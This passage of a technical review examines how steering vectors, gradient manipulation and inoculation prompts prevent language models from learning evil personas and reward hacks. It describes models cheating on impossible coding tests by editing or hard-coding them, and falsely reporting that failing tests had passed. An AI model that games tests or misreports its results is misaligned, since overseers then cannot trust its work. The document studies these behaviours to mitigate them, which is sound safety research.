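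The random vector did disturb the model's predictions, which answers the main objection to this placebo. Before training, the model's average loss on the evil answers was 3.703 per token. Adding the evil vector raised it to 3.968, and adding the random vector raised it to 3.938. The random vector therefore raised the loss about 89% as much as the evil vector did, yet it barely protected the model. So disturbing the model's predictions to this extent during training is not enough to protect it.

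The loss also doesn't explain how protection changes with strength. Protection grew steadily as strength increased, but the evil vector lowers the loss at strengths up to 1 and raises it at higher ones. A strength of 1 reduced evil expression from 91.7 to 63.3, and a strength of 9, where the loss is far above its original level, reduced it to 2.8. Matching two vectors on average loss is useful but incomplete, because they could raise it equally by affecting different tokens.

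A further experiment makes reduced learning an unlikely explanation. Grant and colleagues trained a model without steering until its evil expression reached 91.7, then continued training it on the same data. The score hardly changed without a vector, but ended 61 points lower with the evil vector at a strength of 2. An intervention that only slowed training would have left the existing trait in place. The final score was close to that of a fresh model trained with the same vector. The compensation model predicts this because, under that model, the data and the vector together determine where training settles. Grant and colleagues don't report results for a random vector in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction depends on the vector's direction.

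Conditional learning is harder to dismiss. If any constant signal could serve as a cue, the random vector should also have protected the model, because the program removed both vectors before the test, but it did not. However, evaluating the models with a system prompt not used in training lowered evil expression from 33.3 to 4.8 in the model trained with the evil vector, compared with drops of only 5.3 points in the model trained with the random vector and 6.7 points in the unsteered model. The trait that survived steering with the evil vector was therefore tied much more closely to the training prompt than the trait in the other two models. This dependence apparently comes from the evil vector specifically, since the random vector did not produce it.

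The evidence has two further weaknesses. Grant and colleagues used only one random vector for the evil comparison, so the variation between random directions is unknown. Their unsteered model also scored close to the maximum, so a random vector could have slowed learning noticeably without lowering the final score. Repeating the comparison on the milder data, where the unsteered model scored only 34.3 and the evil vector reduced this to 1.3, would make a moderate slowdown much easier to detect.

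### The cost to wanted learning

The random-vector control shows that protection depends on the vector's direction, but it doesn't show that steering blocks only the unwanted trait. When Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil answers written in capital letters, steering with the evil vector at a strength of 2 also blocked about half of the harmless capitalisation. The table shows how this trade-off changes with steering strength on a separate set of questions.

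| Strength of the evil vector | Evil expression | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

At a strength of 1, the vector removed about a third of the evil expression and only 2% of the capitals. At 3, it removed 80% of the evil expression and 88% of the capitals. The same direction can be selective or indiscriminate depending on its strength. Researchers who test only a strong setting might conclude that steering blocks everything, and those who test only a weak one might miss most of the protection.

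The trade-off also varies between models and traits. For each combination in the next table, Grant and colleagues chose the steering strength that best matched the capitals learned under inoculation prompting. The arrows go from the result of training without steering to the result of training with it.

| Model and trait | Strength | Trait expression | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, evil | 2 | 91.1 → 42.0 | 100% → 98% |
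| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 6 | 93.4 → 49.1 | 100% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, evil | 3 | 94.1 → 67.6 | 100% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 2 | 98.0 → 38.9 | 99% → 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 9 | 99.8 → 96.0 | 99% → 65% |

On Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering removed about half of the evil expression and almost none of the capitals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector removed 4% of the trait and a third of the capitals. If capitals had been the unwanted behaviour, a study might have reported the hallucination vector as a partial defence.

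Grant and colleagues do not report how a random vector affects capitals. That result would help explain why steering along the evil direction halved them. If a random vector of the same length also halved them, the loss would be a generic side effect of pushing the activations so far, while the protection against evil would still be specific. A developer might then reduce the loss without losing the protection, for example by steering at another layer. If capitals stayed near 99% with the random vector, the loss would come from the evil direction itself. The model might treat evil and capitals as parts of one style, because every training example contains both. The second outcome seems more likely, since a random vector that blocked half of the capitals would probably have slowed the learning of evil too.

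A KL penalty is a useful comparison even without a placebo. Kaczér and colleagues also tested an evil vector at several strengths in their experiments on harmful advice, so we can compare the vector with the KL penalty at roughly equal protection.

| Training subject | Defence | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Harmful answers within the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
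| Medicine | KL penalty, 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Medicine | Evil vector, 1.5 | 1.5% | 49.5% |
| Law | None | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Law | KL penalty, 0.1 | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| Law | Evil vector, 2 | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| Security | None | 26.3% | 16.8% |
| Security | KL penalty, 0.1 | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| Security | Evil vector, 3 | 2.0% | 7.5% |

In medicine, the vector kept nearly all of the learning within the subject, while the KL penalty lost about a third of it. In law and security, the two defences were about equal. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. But the comparison suggests that an evil vector sometimes has no advantage over a suitably tuned generic penalty.

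### Effects that have nothing to do with the trait's name

The best sign that steering can act as a regulariser comes from a task unrelated to evil. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about Faroese texts (the FoQA dataset), using five seeds per setting. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 40.68% accuracy. Adding an evil vector during training raised this to 42.52% at a strength of 1, 45.12% at 2 and 48.91% at 5. The standard deviation between seeds was never much above one percentage point, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

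The data contain no evil trait, so the vector cannot have helped by protecting the model from one. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that it may prevent overfitting by acting as a regulariser, but say the reason isn't clear and the effect may be specific to their set-up. They did not train with a random vector. If one of equal length also raised accuracy by eight points, the gain would be generic. If it didn't, something about the evil direction would have to help with Faroese, perhaps by changing how the model handles the instruction format. An inoculation prompt describing the model as evil also raised accuracy, but only to 43.17%.

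This result is compatible with the random-vector control on evil data, because a vector can have a generic effect on one task and a specific effect on another, or both at once. The Faroese result counts against the assumption that steering can only slow learning or leave it unchanged. It also means that better task performance under steering is not evidence that the vector removed a hack or other unwanted behaviour.

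Trait vectors can also affect unwanted behaviours other than the trait they represent. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teach hallucination while steering them with a hallucination vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

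| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusals had happened by a strength of 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96% on every model. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so a study that measured only those and the target trait would have missed the largest effect. On XSTest, another set of prompts, the two Qwen models still complied with at least a quarter of the unsafe requests.

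Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector may largely have counteracted damage from the fine-tuning data, since training on hallucination made models much more compliant than training on sycophancy did. This could be a specific effect, if the hallucination vector overlaps with a direction for compliance. The vector could also have only delayed the damage by slowing training. If a model learns to hallucinate early in training and loses its refusals later, a slower run could end with nearly full hallucination and few lost refusals. Testing a random vector and training for longer would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper has no random-vector control and only a single run at each strength.

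Sycophancy vectors had smaller effects that differed between benchmarks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of successful HarmBench requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. So the side effects of steering don't always make a model safer, and they can't be predicted from the name of the vector. A vector for reward hacking might likewise reduce hacking by making the model more careful in general or less willing to write unusual code.

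### From personas to reward hacks

Fine-tuning on written examples of hacks brings these tests closer to reward hacking. After Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct was trained on about 1,000 such examples, 1.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and adding an evil vector during training reduced this to zero. But the evaluation had only eight questions, so the 1.4% average could come from a single question on which 11% of the answers were misaligned. Sampling more answers to the same questions would not fix this, because the result would still depend on only eight questions.

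Reversing the sign gave somewhat better evidence. Subtracting the evil vector during training raised misalignment on the same eight questions, which a generic regulariser should not do. Similar reversals increased sycophancy in a small model trained on mathematics, and the use of Spanish in a model trained on answers in three languages. However, subtracting the evil vector did not raise misalignment in a model trained on obvious lies. The direction therefore seems to matter in several settings, but not reliably. The experiment with hacks also measured misalignment in conversation rather than hacking, so it does not show whether the model would have exploited fewer loopholes.

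In reinforcement learning, the vector may also stop the model from learning the task. In the GSM8K experiment by Kaczér and colleagues, ordinary GRPO raised mean accuracy over three seeds to 90.7%. Training with an evil vector at a strength of 1 left it at 66.0%, about the same as before training, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38.3%. The environment contained no deliberate loophole. If there had been one, the steered model might well have hacked very little, but a researcher who looked only at the hacking rate would have mistaken a failure to learn for a defence. This experiment also lacked a random-vector control, so it is unclear whether evil vectors in particular interfere with GRPO or whether any vector of that length would.

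The contrast with supervised fine-tuning may arise because the model writes its own answers in reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers are fixed and the vector only changes how the model learns from them. In reinforcement learning, a vector that is active while the model writes also changes which answers the algorithm can reinforce.

A hacking vector could either speed up or hinder the learning of hacks. In the LeetCode environment, the model attempts a hack in 0.09% of its answers before training, so a group of 16 answers has a 1.4% chance of containing an attempt. If a vector raised the rate to 10%, that chance would be 81%, and training would find the hack much sooner. If the vector made nearly every answer a successful hack, GRPO would have almost nothing to learn from, as with a prompt that has this effect. The vector could then reduce hacking more than a random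 vector does, even though training had not compensated for the push. To check this, a researcher would have to record the hacking rate and the spread of rewards within groups while the vector is active, and measure programming skill with the loophole closed.

Concept ablation fine-tuning is a related method that removes a direction during training instead of adding one, so that the model cannot use the corresponding concept while it learns. If $\hat v$ is the direction of the concept, the program replaces each activation $h$ with

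$$h - (h^\top \hat v)\,\hat v.$$

A random direction is a much weaker placebo for this method, which removes a direction, than for preventative steering, which adds a vector. An added placebo vector can have exactly the same length as the real one, but the effect of removing a direction depends on how much of the activation lies along it. For a random direction in 3,584 dimensions, that is on average only 0.03% of the activation's squared length. Far more may lie along the direction of a real concept, so removing it could have a larger effect simply because it takes more away. A fairer placebo would remove an unrelated direction that accounts for as much of the activation as the concept does.

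## Manipulating the proposed cause directly

A placebo can show that a steering vector's direction matters, but not what the direction does during training. In a stronger test, the researcher names a quantity through which the intervention is supposed to work, then raises, lowers or removes it and checks whether the trait changes as predicted. Grant and colleagues did this for preventative steering. They chose the push that the training data exert on the model's activations along the evil vector.

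### Sufficiency, necessity and mediation

Suppose that steering during training changes a quantity $M$, and that $M$ in turn changes how evil the model becomes. $M$ is then a mediator, and two tests show how much of the effect depends on it:

- $M$ is sufficient if setting it to its value under steering, without using the steering vector, protects the model equally well.
- $M$ is necessary if steering no longer protects the model once the researcher stops $M$ from changing.

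*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, defines a mechanism as a causal chain from a cause to an effect. Manipulating a mediator tests a link in the middle of that chain, while a placebo comparison covers only its two ends.

Many mediators are only partly necessary, so it helps to measure how much of the effect passes through them. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024) sets out the standard notation for this. Let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the evil expression after training with steering on ($a=1$) or off ($a=0$), while $M$ takes the value it would have under $a'$. The total effect of steering is then

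$$Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0)) = \big[Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))\big] + \big[Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))\big].$$

The first bracket is the part of the effect that passes through $M$, and the second is the part that takes other routes. Ordinary training never produces the mixed case $Y(1,M(0))$, in which the vector is present but $M$ has the value it would have without the vector. A researcher has to intervene on $M$ to observe that case.

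### The gradient along the trait vector

For each token $t$, the program can calculate how the loss $L$ would respond to a small change in the activation $h_t$. The direction that lowers the loss fastest is

$$g_t = -\nabla_{h_t} L.$$

Grant and colleagues measured the cosine between $g_t$ and the evil vector, averaged over tokens. The push is amplifying if the cosine is positive, meaning that the data push the activations towards evil, and attenuating if it is negative.

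At layer 20 of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 200 evil examples produced an average push of 0.0122 along the evil vector. Adding the evil vector at a strength of 2 changed this to −0.0214, so the same examples now pushed the model away from evil. Adding a random vector of equal length created an even larger attenuating push along its own direction, but it did not reverse the push along the evil vector. The data barely push the model along a random direction, so there was almost no push in that direction to reverse.

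These cosines are tiny, about the size of the cosine typically found between a single gradient and a random direction. They are still informative because they are averages over all the answer tokens in 200 examples, so chance deviations largely cancel.

During steered training, the attenuating push weakened from −0.0226 to −0.0040. When Grant and colleagues remeasured the same checkpoints without the vector, the push towards evil had grown from 0.0122 to 0.0308. Both changes are consistent with training compensating for the vector. The activations come close to what the data require while the vector is in place, but fall further short than before training once it is removed.

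The gradient $g_t$ describes a change to the activations, but training can only change the weights. If the matrix $J_t$ describes how $h_t$ responds to small changes in the weights, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the activation by about

$$\Delta h_t \approx \eta \sum_{t'} J_t J_{t'}^\top g_{t'}.$$

The products $J_t J_{t'}^\top$ mix tokens and directions, so the activation may not move along $g_t$. Grant and colleagues therefore took one training step on each of 100 evil examples and measured the change in activations with the steering vector removed. Steering during the step turned this change away from evil, relative to an unsteered step, in all 100 examples at layers 20 and 24 and in 88 at layer 16.

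### Forcing, reversing and removing the push

The reversed gradient could still be a side effect of whatever protects the model. To test this, Grant and colleagues changed the gradient itself. Let $s = g_t \cdot \hat v$ be its component along the evil direction $\hat v$. At every token and after each of the 28 layers, the program replaced $s$ with one of three values:

- forced attenuation uses $-|s|$, which reverses any push towards evil and leaves the others alone;
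- forced amplification uses $|s|$, which reverses any push away from evil;
- removal uses 0.

These changes affect only the learning step. In the runs without a defence, the model made its predictions with no vector or added prompt. Each run made one pass through 4,681 examples, whereas the main experiments made three. The table shows evil expression after training.

| Training data and defence | Manipulated direction | No manipulation | Forced attenuation | Forced amplification | Removal |
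|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, no defence | Evil | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Evil, steering | Evil | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Evil, inoculation prompts | Evil | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |
| Normal, no defence | Evil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |
| Evil, no defence | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Evil, steering | Random | 23.6 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 20.8 |

Forced attenuation prevented almost all evil expression without a steering vector. Forced amplification made the model evil even when it trained on normal answers. The same changes along a random direction had no real effect on the undefended model, so the result depends on the evil direction. These results are strong evidence that the push along this direction can cause or prevent the trait.

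The experiment is weaker evidence that the push explains steering, because the forced pushes are unnaturally strong. In ordinary training, some tokens push towards evil and others away from it, so the pushes partly cancel, whereas forcing gives them all the same sign. The experiment therefore shows that a strong attenuating push is enough, but not that the milder push under steering would be.

Forcing also damages the model. Amplification on the evil data cut coherence from 89.4 to 31.0 on a judge model's scale of 0 to 100. With forced attenuation, coherence was 81.8 after one pass but 0.0 after three. By then, the activations' average position along the evil vector had moved from −22.8 to −859.8, compared with −30.2 after ordinary steering. The push from steering fades as the model adapts, but a forced push does not. A model that produces only nonsense will score zero for evil, so the result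 after three passes can't be used to judge whether forced attenuation protects the model.

### How much of steering's effect passes through the push

The removal runs come closest to a mediation test. Steering lowered evil expression by 66.4 points, from 90.0 to 23.6. When the gradient component was removed from both the steered and unsteered runs, steering still lowered it by 46.4 points, from 89.6 to 43.2. About 70% of the effect therefore remained without any push along the evil vector. Inoculation prompts lowered evil expression by 88.8 points without the removal and 88.5 with it, so their protection doesn't depend on this component.

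The remaining 30% is a rough estimate of the part of steering's effect that passes through the push. Removal sets the component to zero, while the mixed case $Y(1,M(0))$ would set it to its slightly amplifying value in an unsteered run. That would probably weaken the defence further, so 30% may be too low. The upper limit is unclear because forced amplification, which cancelled the defence entirely, is much stronger than the natural push. The reported errors cover variation between answers but not between training runs. Manipulating a random direction under steering gave scores from 20.8 to 31.0, which suggests that differences of several points can arise by chance, although the rise to 43.2 is larger than that.

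Removal did nothing to the undefended model, although forcing had a large effect. Removal takes away only one direction of 3,584 at each layer, and the model can fit the same evil answers with the others. The activations can even move along the evil vector when the gradient has no component there, because the products $J_t J_{t'}^\top$ mix directions.

Most of steering's effect on the gradient is also in directions other than the evil vector. Grant and colleagues split the change in the gradient into perpendicular parts. The largest part accounted for 65.2% of the change's squared size and had a cosine of only 0.254 with the evil vector. In total, at most about 8% of the squared size lay along the evil vector. Manipulating the largest part would be a natural next test, since that part might account for much of the 70% that the removal runs leave unexplained.

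The size of the gradient shift also does not predict how well a defence works. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering shifted the cosine by −0.068 and left evil expression at 55.8, while inoculation prompts shifted it by only −0.0098 but left evil expression at 0.9. In another experiment, steering blocked a habit of answering in Spanish even though the cosine at the chosen strength was still positive.

The manipulations also have only a random direction as a control. A different trait's vector would be a stricter control, because it would show whether forcing the gradient along any meaningful direction can disrupt the learning of evil. The inoculation runs also stop early. Evil expression under inoculation prompts was 1.2 after one pass but about 32 after three in the main experiments, so the removal test provides little evidence about why that protection later weakens.

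### The loss and the gradient measure related things

Another explanation of preventative steering is that the vector already accounts for the evil in the answers, which lowers the loss and leaves the model less to learn. This explanation is mathematically linked to the gradient explanation, although the two sound like alternatives.

Write $L(\varepsilon)$ for the loss when the program adds $\varepsilon v$ to the activation at every token. Increasing $\varepsilon$ slightly moves each activation by a small amount along $v$, so the chain rule gives

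$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} L \cdot v = -\sum_t g_t \cdot v.$$

The total push along the vector is therefore the negative slope of the loss with respect to the vector's strength. The push is amplifying while a stronger vector still lowers the loss and attenuating once a stronger vector raises it, so it changes sign where the loss is lowest.

The measurements agree with this. For the evil vector, the loss was lowest at a strength of about 0.75, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The match is approximate because the average cosine weights all tokens equally, while tokens with large gradients contribute most to the slope. Across 44 combinations of vectors, data and prompts, the cosine changed sign within 0.41 of the strength that minimised the loss, with a median distance of 0.18.

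The reversed gradient at a strength of 2 therefore shows that this strength is past the loss minimum, so the vector supplies more of the evil direction than fitting the data requires. Inoculation prompts moved the minimum to 0.25, so they had already supplied most of what was needed along this direction. This explains why the cosine under the prompts was close to zero, at 0.0023. The loss and the gradient both summarise the same errors, so a study that reports both has less independent evidence than it may appear to have.

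The final activations give another reason to doubt that the evil direction explains all of the model's evil behaviour. Steered training moved the activations away from evil, so if evil behaviour depended only on the position along this direction, the model should have ended up no more evil than before. But it still scored 33.3 for evil. The model must have learned some of its evil behaviour in a way that this direction doesn't capture, at least on the texts where Grant and colleagues measured the activations.

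### Steering a finished model

A researcher can also manipulate a proposed cause after training, by applying a vector while the model works on a task. The weights stay fixed, so slower learning cannot explain a fall in hacking. But the fall could still be a generic effect of applying any vector, so this test needs placebo directions too.

*Breaking Bad* provides the most detailed comparison. Its "task badness" direction is the difference between a model's activations on stories about everyday tasks going badly and on stories about tasks going well. None of the stories involve hacking. The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B on coding tasks whose tests contradict each other, so the model can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. The steering strength is a fraction of the activation's length, and a negative value means the direction was subtracted. The table gives the results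 for one task. Its last column shows how often, in runs without cheating, the model pointed out the contradiction after a rejected attempt.

| Strength | Runs with cheating | Replies that point out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

Cheating fell steadily as the strength increased, though the last column suggests that the fall had more than one cause. At −0.25, the model still understood that the tests were impossible but kept trying honest solutions for longer. At −0.5, in 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. A model that believes it has succeeded has no reason to cheat, so the final fall to zero partly reflects a failure to notice its own mistakes.

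Ordinary capability tests would barely have revealed this problem. At −0.5, scores fell by 5.8 points on GSM8K and by 3.7 on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. The model also solved the version of the task with consistent tests in all 20 runs, but that control cannot reveal the problem, because when the task is solvable, the model's belief that its tests have passed is usually correct.

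At the milder strength of −0.25, the experiment compared several directions:

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating | Fall from 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Task badness | 39% | 58 points |
| Desperation | 64% | 33 points |
| Hard task, but progressing | 77% | 20 points |
| Impossible task | 80% | 17 points |
| Nostalgia | 83% | 14 points |
| Random | about 97% | about 0 |

With a random direction as the placebo, essentially the whole fall in cheating depends on the vector's direction, but subtracting nostalgia, an emotion with no obvious connection to the task, accounts for 14 of the 58 points. The name "task badness" may also be too narrow, because much of the effect may come from a general negative mood. When the experimenters split the vector into an emotional part and a remainder, and steered with each at the same strength, the emotional part lowered cheating to 33% and the remainder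 only to 70%.

These strengths are also far outside the natural range. In runs that ended in cheating, activity along the direction rose before the hack from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. A strength of 0.25 is about ten times that 2.3-point rise. On another task, adding the direction at 0.125 raised cheating by 34 points. If the effect were proportional, the natural rise would add about 6 points. This estimate is crude, and steering at one layer may understate the direction's influence, but the direction probably explains only part of natural hacking.

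The effect varied between models and tasks. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting the direction lowered cheating on the impossible coding tasks and adding it raised cheating, but steering had no effect on a business task in which the model could copy a competitor's work.

### Changing only unusually high activations

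One way to avoid unnatural strengths is to act only when the activation is already high along the hacking direction. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tested this on Qwen3.5-27B. Their method, activation capping, replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h - \max(0,\; h\cdot\hat v - \tau)\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the hacking direction and $\tau$ is a threshold. Activations below the threshold stay as they are, and higher ones come down to it. Capping therefore resembles a removal test more closely than subtracting a fixed vector does.

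Meek and colleagues tried to separate hacking from the circumstances in which it occurs. A model tends to decide whether to hack near the end of its reasoning, just before it acts, whichever way it decides. The directions for hacking and for declining to hack therefore overlapped, with a cosine of 0.35. To remove the overlap, they scaled both directions to length 1 and subtracted one from the other. If $a$ and $b$ are the scaled directions, then $(a-b)\cdot(a+b) = 0$, so the difference has no component along their common part, $a+b$.

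Without steering, the model hacked on 27% of the impossible problems and solved 75% of the original ones. Capping reduced hacking to 3% or less in the best cases, with no significant loss of capability. The best result came from adding a vector that the researchers optimised to make honest statements more likely and hacking statements less likely. With it, the model hacked on 0% of the impossible problems and solved 82% of the original ones.

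The optimised vector is a good mitigation but a poor test of mechanism, because it could suppress hacking by creating a strong tendency to decline without changing whatever normally causes the hack. The researchers translated the vector into the words it promotes, but the result was hard to interpret. A prompt containing rules against hacking also lowered the rate to 2%, so very different interventions can reach nearly the same result. The main comparison doesn't include a random direction as a control, so we can't tell how much of the effect is generic.

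A direction can also be a good sign of hacking without determining how much a model hacks. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on different mixtures of harmless and hacking examples, then placed them in a text game where they could choose an easy grader or falsely claim success. The model trained only on hacks had the highest average score, 0.966, from a hack detector that reads activations, but it exploited the game in 1.9% of its steps. A model trained on an equal mixture scored 0.894 and exploited the game in 45.0% of its steps. Subtracting a hacking direction reduced exploitation in some of the mixed models, but not uniformly, and Wilhelm and Kao present steering as a way to probe the direction's role, not as a complete remedy.

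### From finished models back to training

Steering a finished model shows that its hacking depends on a direction, but it does not show that training needs this direction to produce hacking. A model that cannot learn a hack along one direction may learn it along another. Although the evil direction strongly affects behaviour, Grant and colleagues found that removing it from the gradient barely changed how evil the undefended model became.

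Training could also change the cause itself. In *Breaking Bad*, Qwen's activity along the task-badness direction fell sharply after a hack. The paper suggests that if such hacks also earn reward, reinforcement learning might strengthen the path from repeated failure to cheating. Steering a fixed model can't test this, because no reward updates its weights.

Removing part of a trained model tests more directly what training produced. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* describes a method that trains a separate adapter to hold the unwanted behaviour, then deletes the adapter. Before the deletion, models hacked in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, they almost never hacked and still outperformed the original model on the intended task. The adapter's weights were therefore necessary for the hacking. But because the method is designed to collect hacks in that adapter,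 the result does not show where ordinary training would store them or how another intervention would prevent them.

Tuning the steering strength can also select a setting that suppresses hacking by chance or by impairing the model. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) adds and removes concept directions in models trained by GRPO on a coding reward with loopholes. To reduce this risk, it selects the layer and strength on separate problems and fixes them before the final test.

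The full mediation test for reward hacking would manipulate the gradient along a hacking vector during reinforcement learning in an environment with a loophole. The gradient would be harder to interpret than in supervised fine-tuning, because the reward in GRPO stops pushing the model in any direction once every answer in a group is a successful hack. If the gradient doesn't push towards hacking, the intervention may have blocked it, or the model may already be hacking in every answer. The researcher therefore has to record the hacking rate within each group alongside the gradient.

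## Inoculation prompts and learning tied to a cue

Inoculation prompting resembles preventative steering, but it uses a sentence asking for the unwanted behaviour instead of a vector. The model can learn to treat that sentence as a cue. If an inoculated model hacks less, it may have learned little hacking in general, or it may have learned to hack mainly when it sees the prompt or something like it.

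### Why asking for a hack might prevent it

Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. One group was Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, and the other was Tan, Woodruff and colleagues. Wichers and colleagues expect a prompt to protect better if it elicits the behaviour more strongly before training.

The loss used in supervised fine-tuning may explain why. If the model gives a hack probability $p$, the loss on an example containing that hack is $-\ln p$, and its gradient with respect to the hack's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, has size $1-p$. A prompt that raises $p$ from 1% to 90% before training reduces the size of this gradient from 0.99 to 0.1.

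A simplified model shows how this differs from learning a cue. Suppose the behaviour's log-odds under the training prompt are $g + c$. The general part $g$ applies under any prompt, while $c$ applies only when the training prompt is present, so only $g$ matters after the developer removes the prompt. Let $g$ start at −5, which is a probability of 0.7%, and let training continue until $g + c$ reaches 5, or 99.3%. If a share $s$ of the increase goes into $c$, the general part ends at

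$$g_{\text{end}} = -5 + (1-s)(10 - c_0),$$

where $c_0$ is the prompt's effect before training. The table compares an irrelevant prompt ($c_0 = 0$) with an inoculation prompt ($c_0 = 7$).

| Training prompt | With the prompt, before training | Without the prompt, after training, $s$ = 10% | Without the prompt, after training, $s$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.7% | 98% | 50% |
| Inoculation | 88% | 9% | 3% |

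The inoculation prompt protects the model even if the model ties little of its learning to the prompt, whereas the irrelevant prompt protects it only if the model ties a lot of its learning to that prompt. The first row also applies to a wanted skill that the inoculation prompt does not elicit, so at $s$ = 50% the model would lose much of that skill too. Therefore, when an irrelevant prompt protects the model or an inoculation prompt damages wanted skills, either result is a sign that the prompt has become a cue.

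### The test on reward hacking

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Each prompt showed the model one test case, and the example answers hard-coded the expected output. For example, a function meant to find the smallest prime divisor always returned 2. They counted an answer as correct if it passed the visible test and two hidden ones, and as a hack if it passed only the visible one.

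Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, on data that contained only hacks. Inoculation lowered the hacking rate and raised the share of correct solutions, compared with training without it. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems than before training, so those two prompts can't have worked by blocking all learning. The researchers suggest that the model still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacks.

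The placebos were four instructions unrelated to hacking, such as a request to avoid C#. One of them matches an inoculation prompt unusually closely. The inoculation prompt says that the model "in this environment" is being judged on whether its code passes the test, and should make sure it does even if the solution isn't general. The placebo has the same opening and structure, but asks for code that works in Python 3 even if it won't work in Python 2. The two prompts have 33 and 38 words. All four placebos did much worse than the inoculation prompts, which is good evidence that the content of the prompt matters. If the benefit came merely from changing the prompt between training and testing, the placebos would have helped too.

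The evidence that elicitation explains the protection is weaker. Wichers and colleagues compared how strongly each prompt elicited the unwanted behaviour before training with how well it worked as an inoculation prompt. The correlation was 0.57 for reward hacking in instruction-tuned Mixtral, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for relying on a false correlation in restaurant reviews. A correlation of 0.57 means elicitation accounts for about a third of the variation in how well the prompts worked. The calculation included some neutral and unrelated prompts, so part of the correlation may only reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts.

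An inoculation prompt doesn't have to elicit hacking before training to reduce it afterwards. For Qwen2-7B, none of the prompts elicited any hacking before training, yet they still reduced it afterwards. With Mixtral, a worked example of a hack was also an effective inoculation prompt, though it didn't elicit hacks. A relevant prompt may need only a few training steps to start eliciting the hack, after which it would work as the simplified model describes.

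Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. In the sycophancy experiment, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same prompt with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so an inoculation prompt also changes how many hacks the algorithm can reinforce. Suppose that hacks earn a high reward, all other answers earn a low one, and GRPO compares large groups of answers. The average push on the hack's log-odds is then

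$$p(1-p)\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} + (1-p)\,p\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The first term comes from the hacks, which GRPO makes more likely, and the second from the other answers, which it makes less likely.

| Hacking rate under the training prompt | Push in supervised fine-tuning | Push in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
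| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.03 |

A prompt that raises hacking from 0.09% to 50% halves the push towards hacking in supervised fine-tuning but multiplies it by about 17 in GRPO. The prompt can still protect the model, because hacking has less room to increase before every answer is a hack and learning stops. But the model also starts learning to hack sooner, which may be one reason inoculation prompts gave only modest and uneven protection in the LeetCode environment.

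The prompt can also crowd out honest solutions, which leaves the model with less useful programming to learn from. Recontextualisation avoids this by using different prompts for writing and for learning. The model writes answers $y_i$ to an ordinary prompt $x$, and the program then updates the model as if it had written them for a prompt $x'$ that asks for hacks:

$$\sum_i A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x').$$

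Azarbal and colleagues tested this approach in 2025. Tan and colleagues report that it can reduce specification gaming, a broader term for exploiting a badly specified objective. A drawback of changing the prompt is that the model now learns from answers it might not have written under $x'$.

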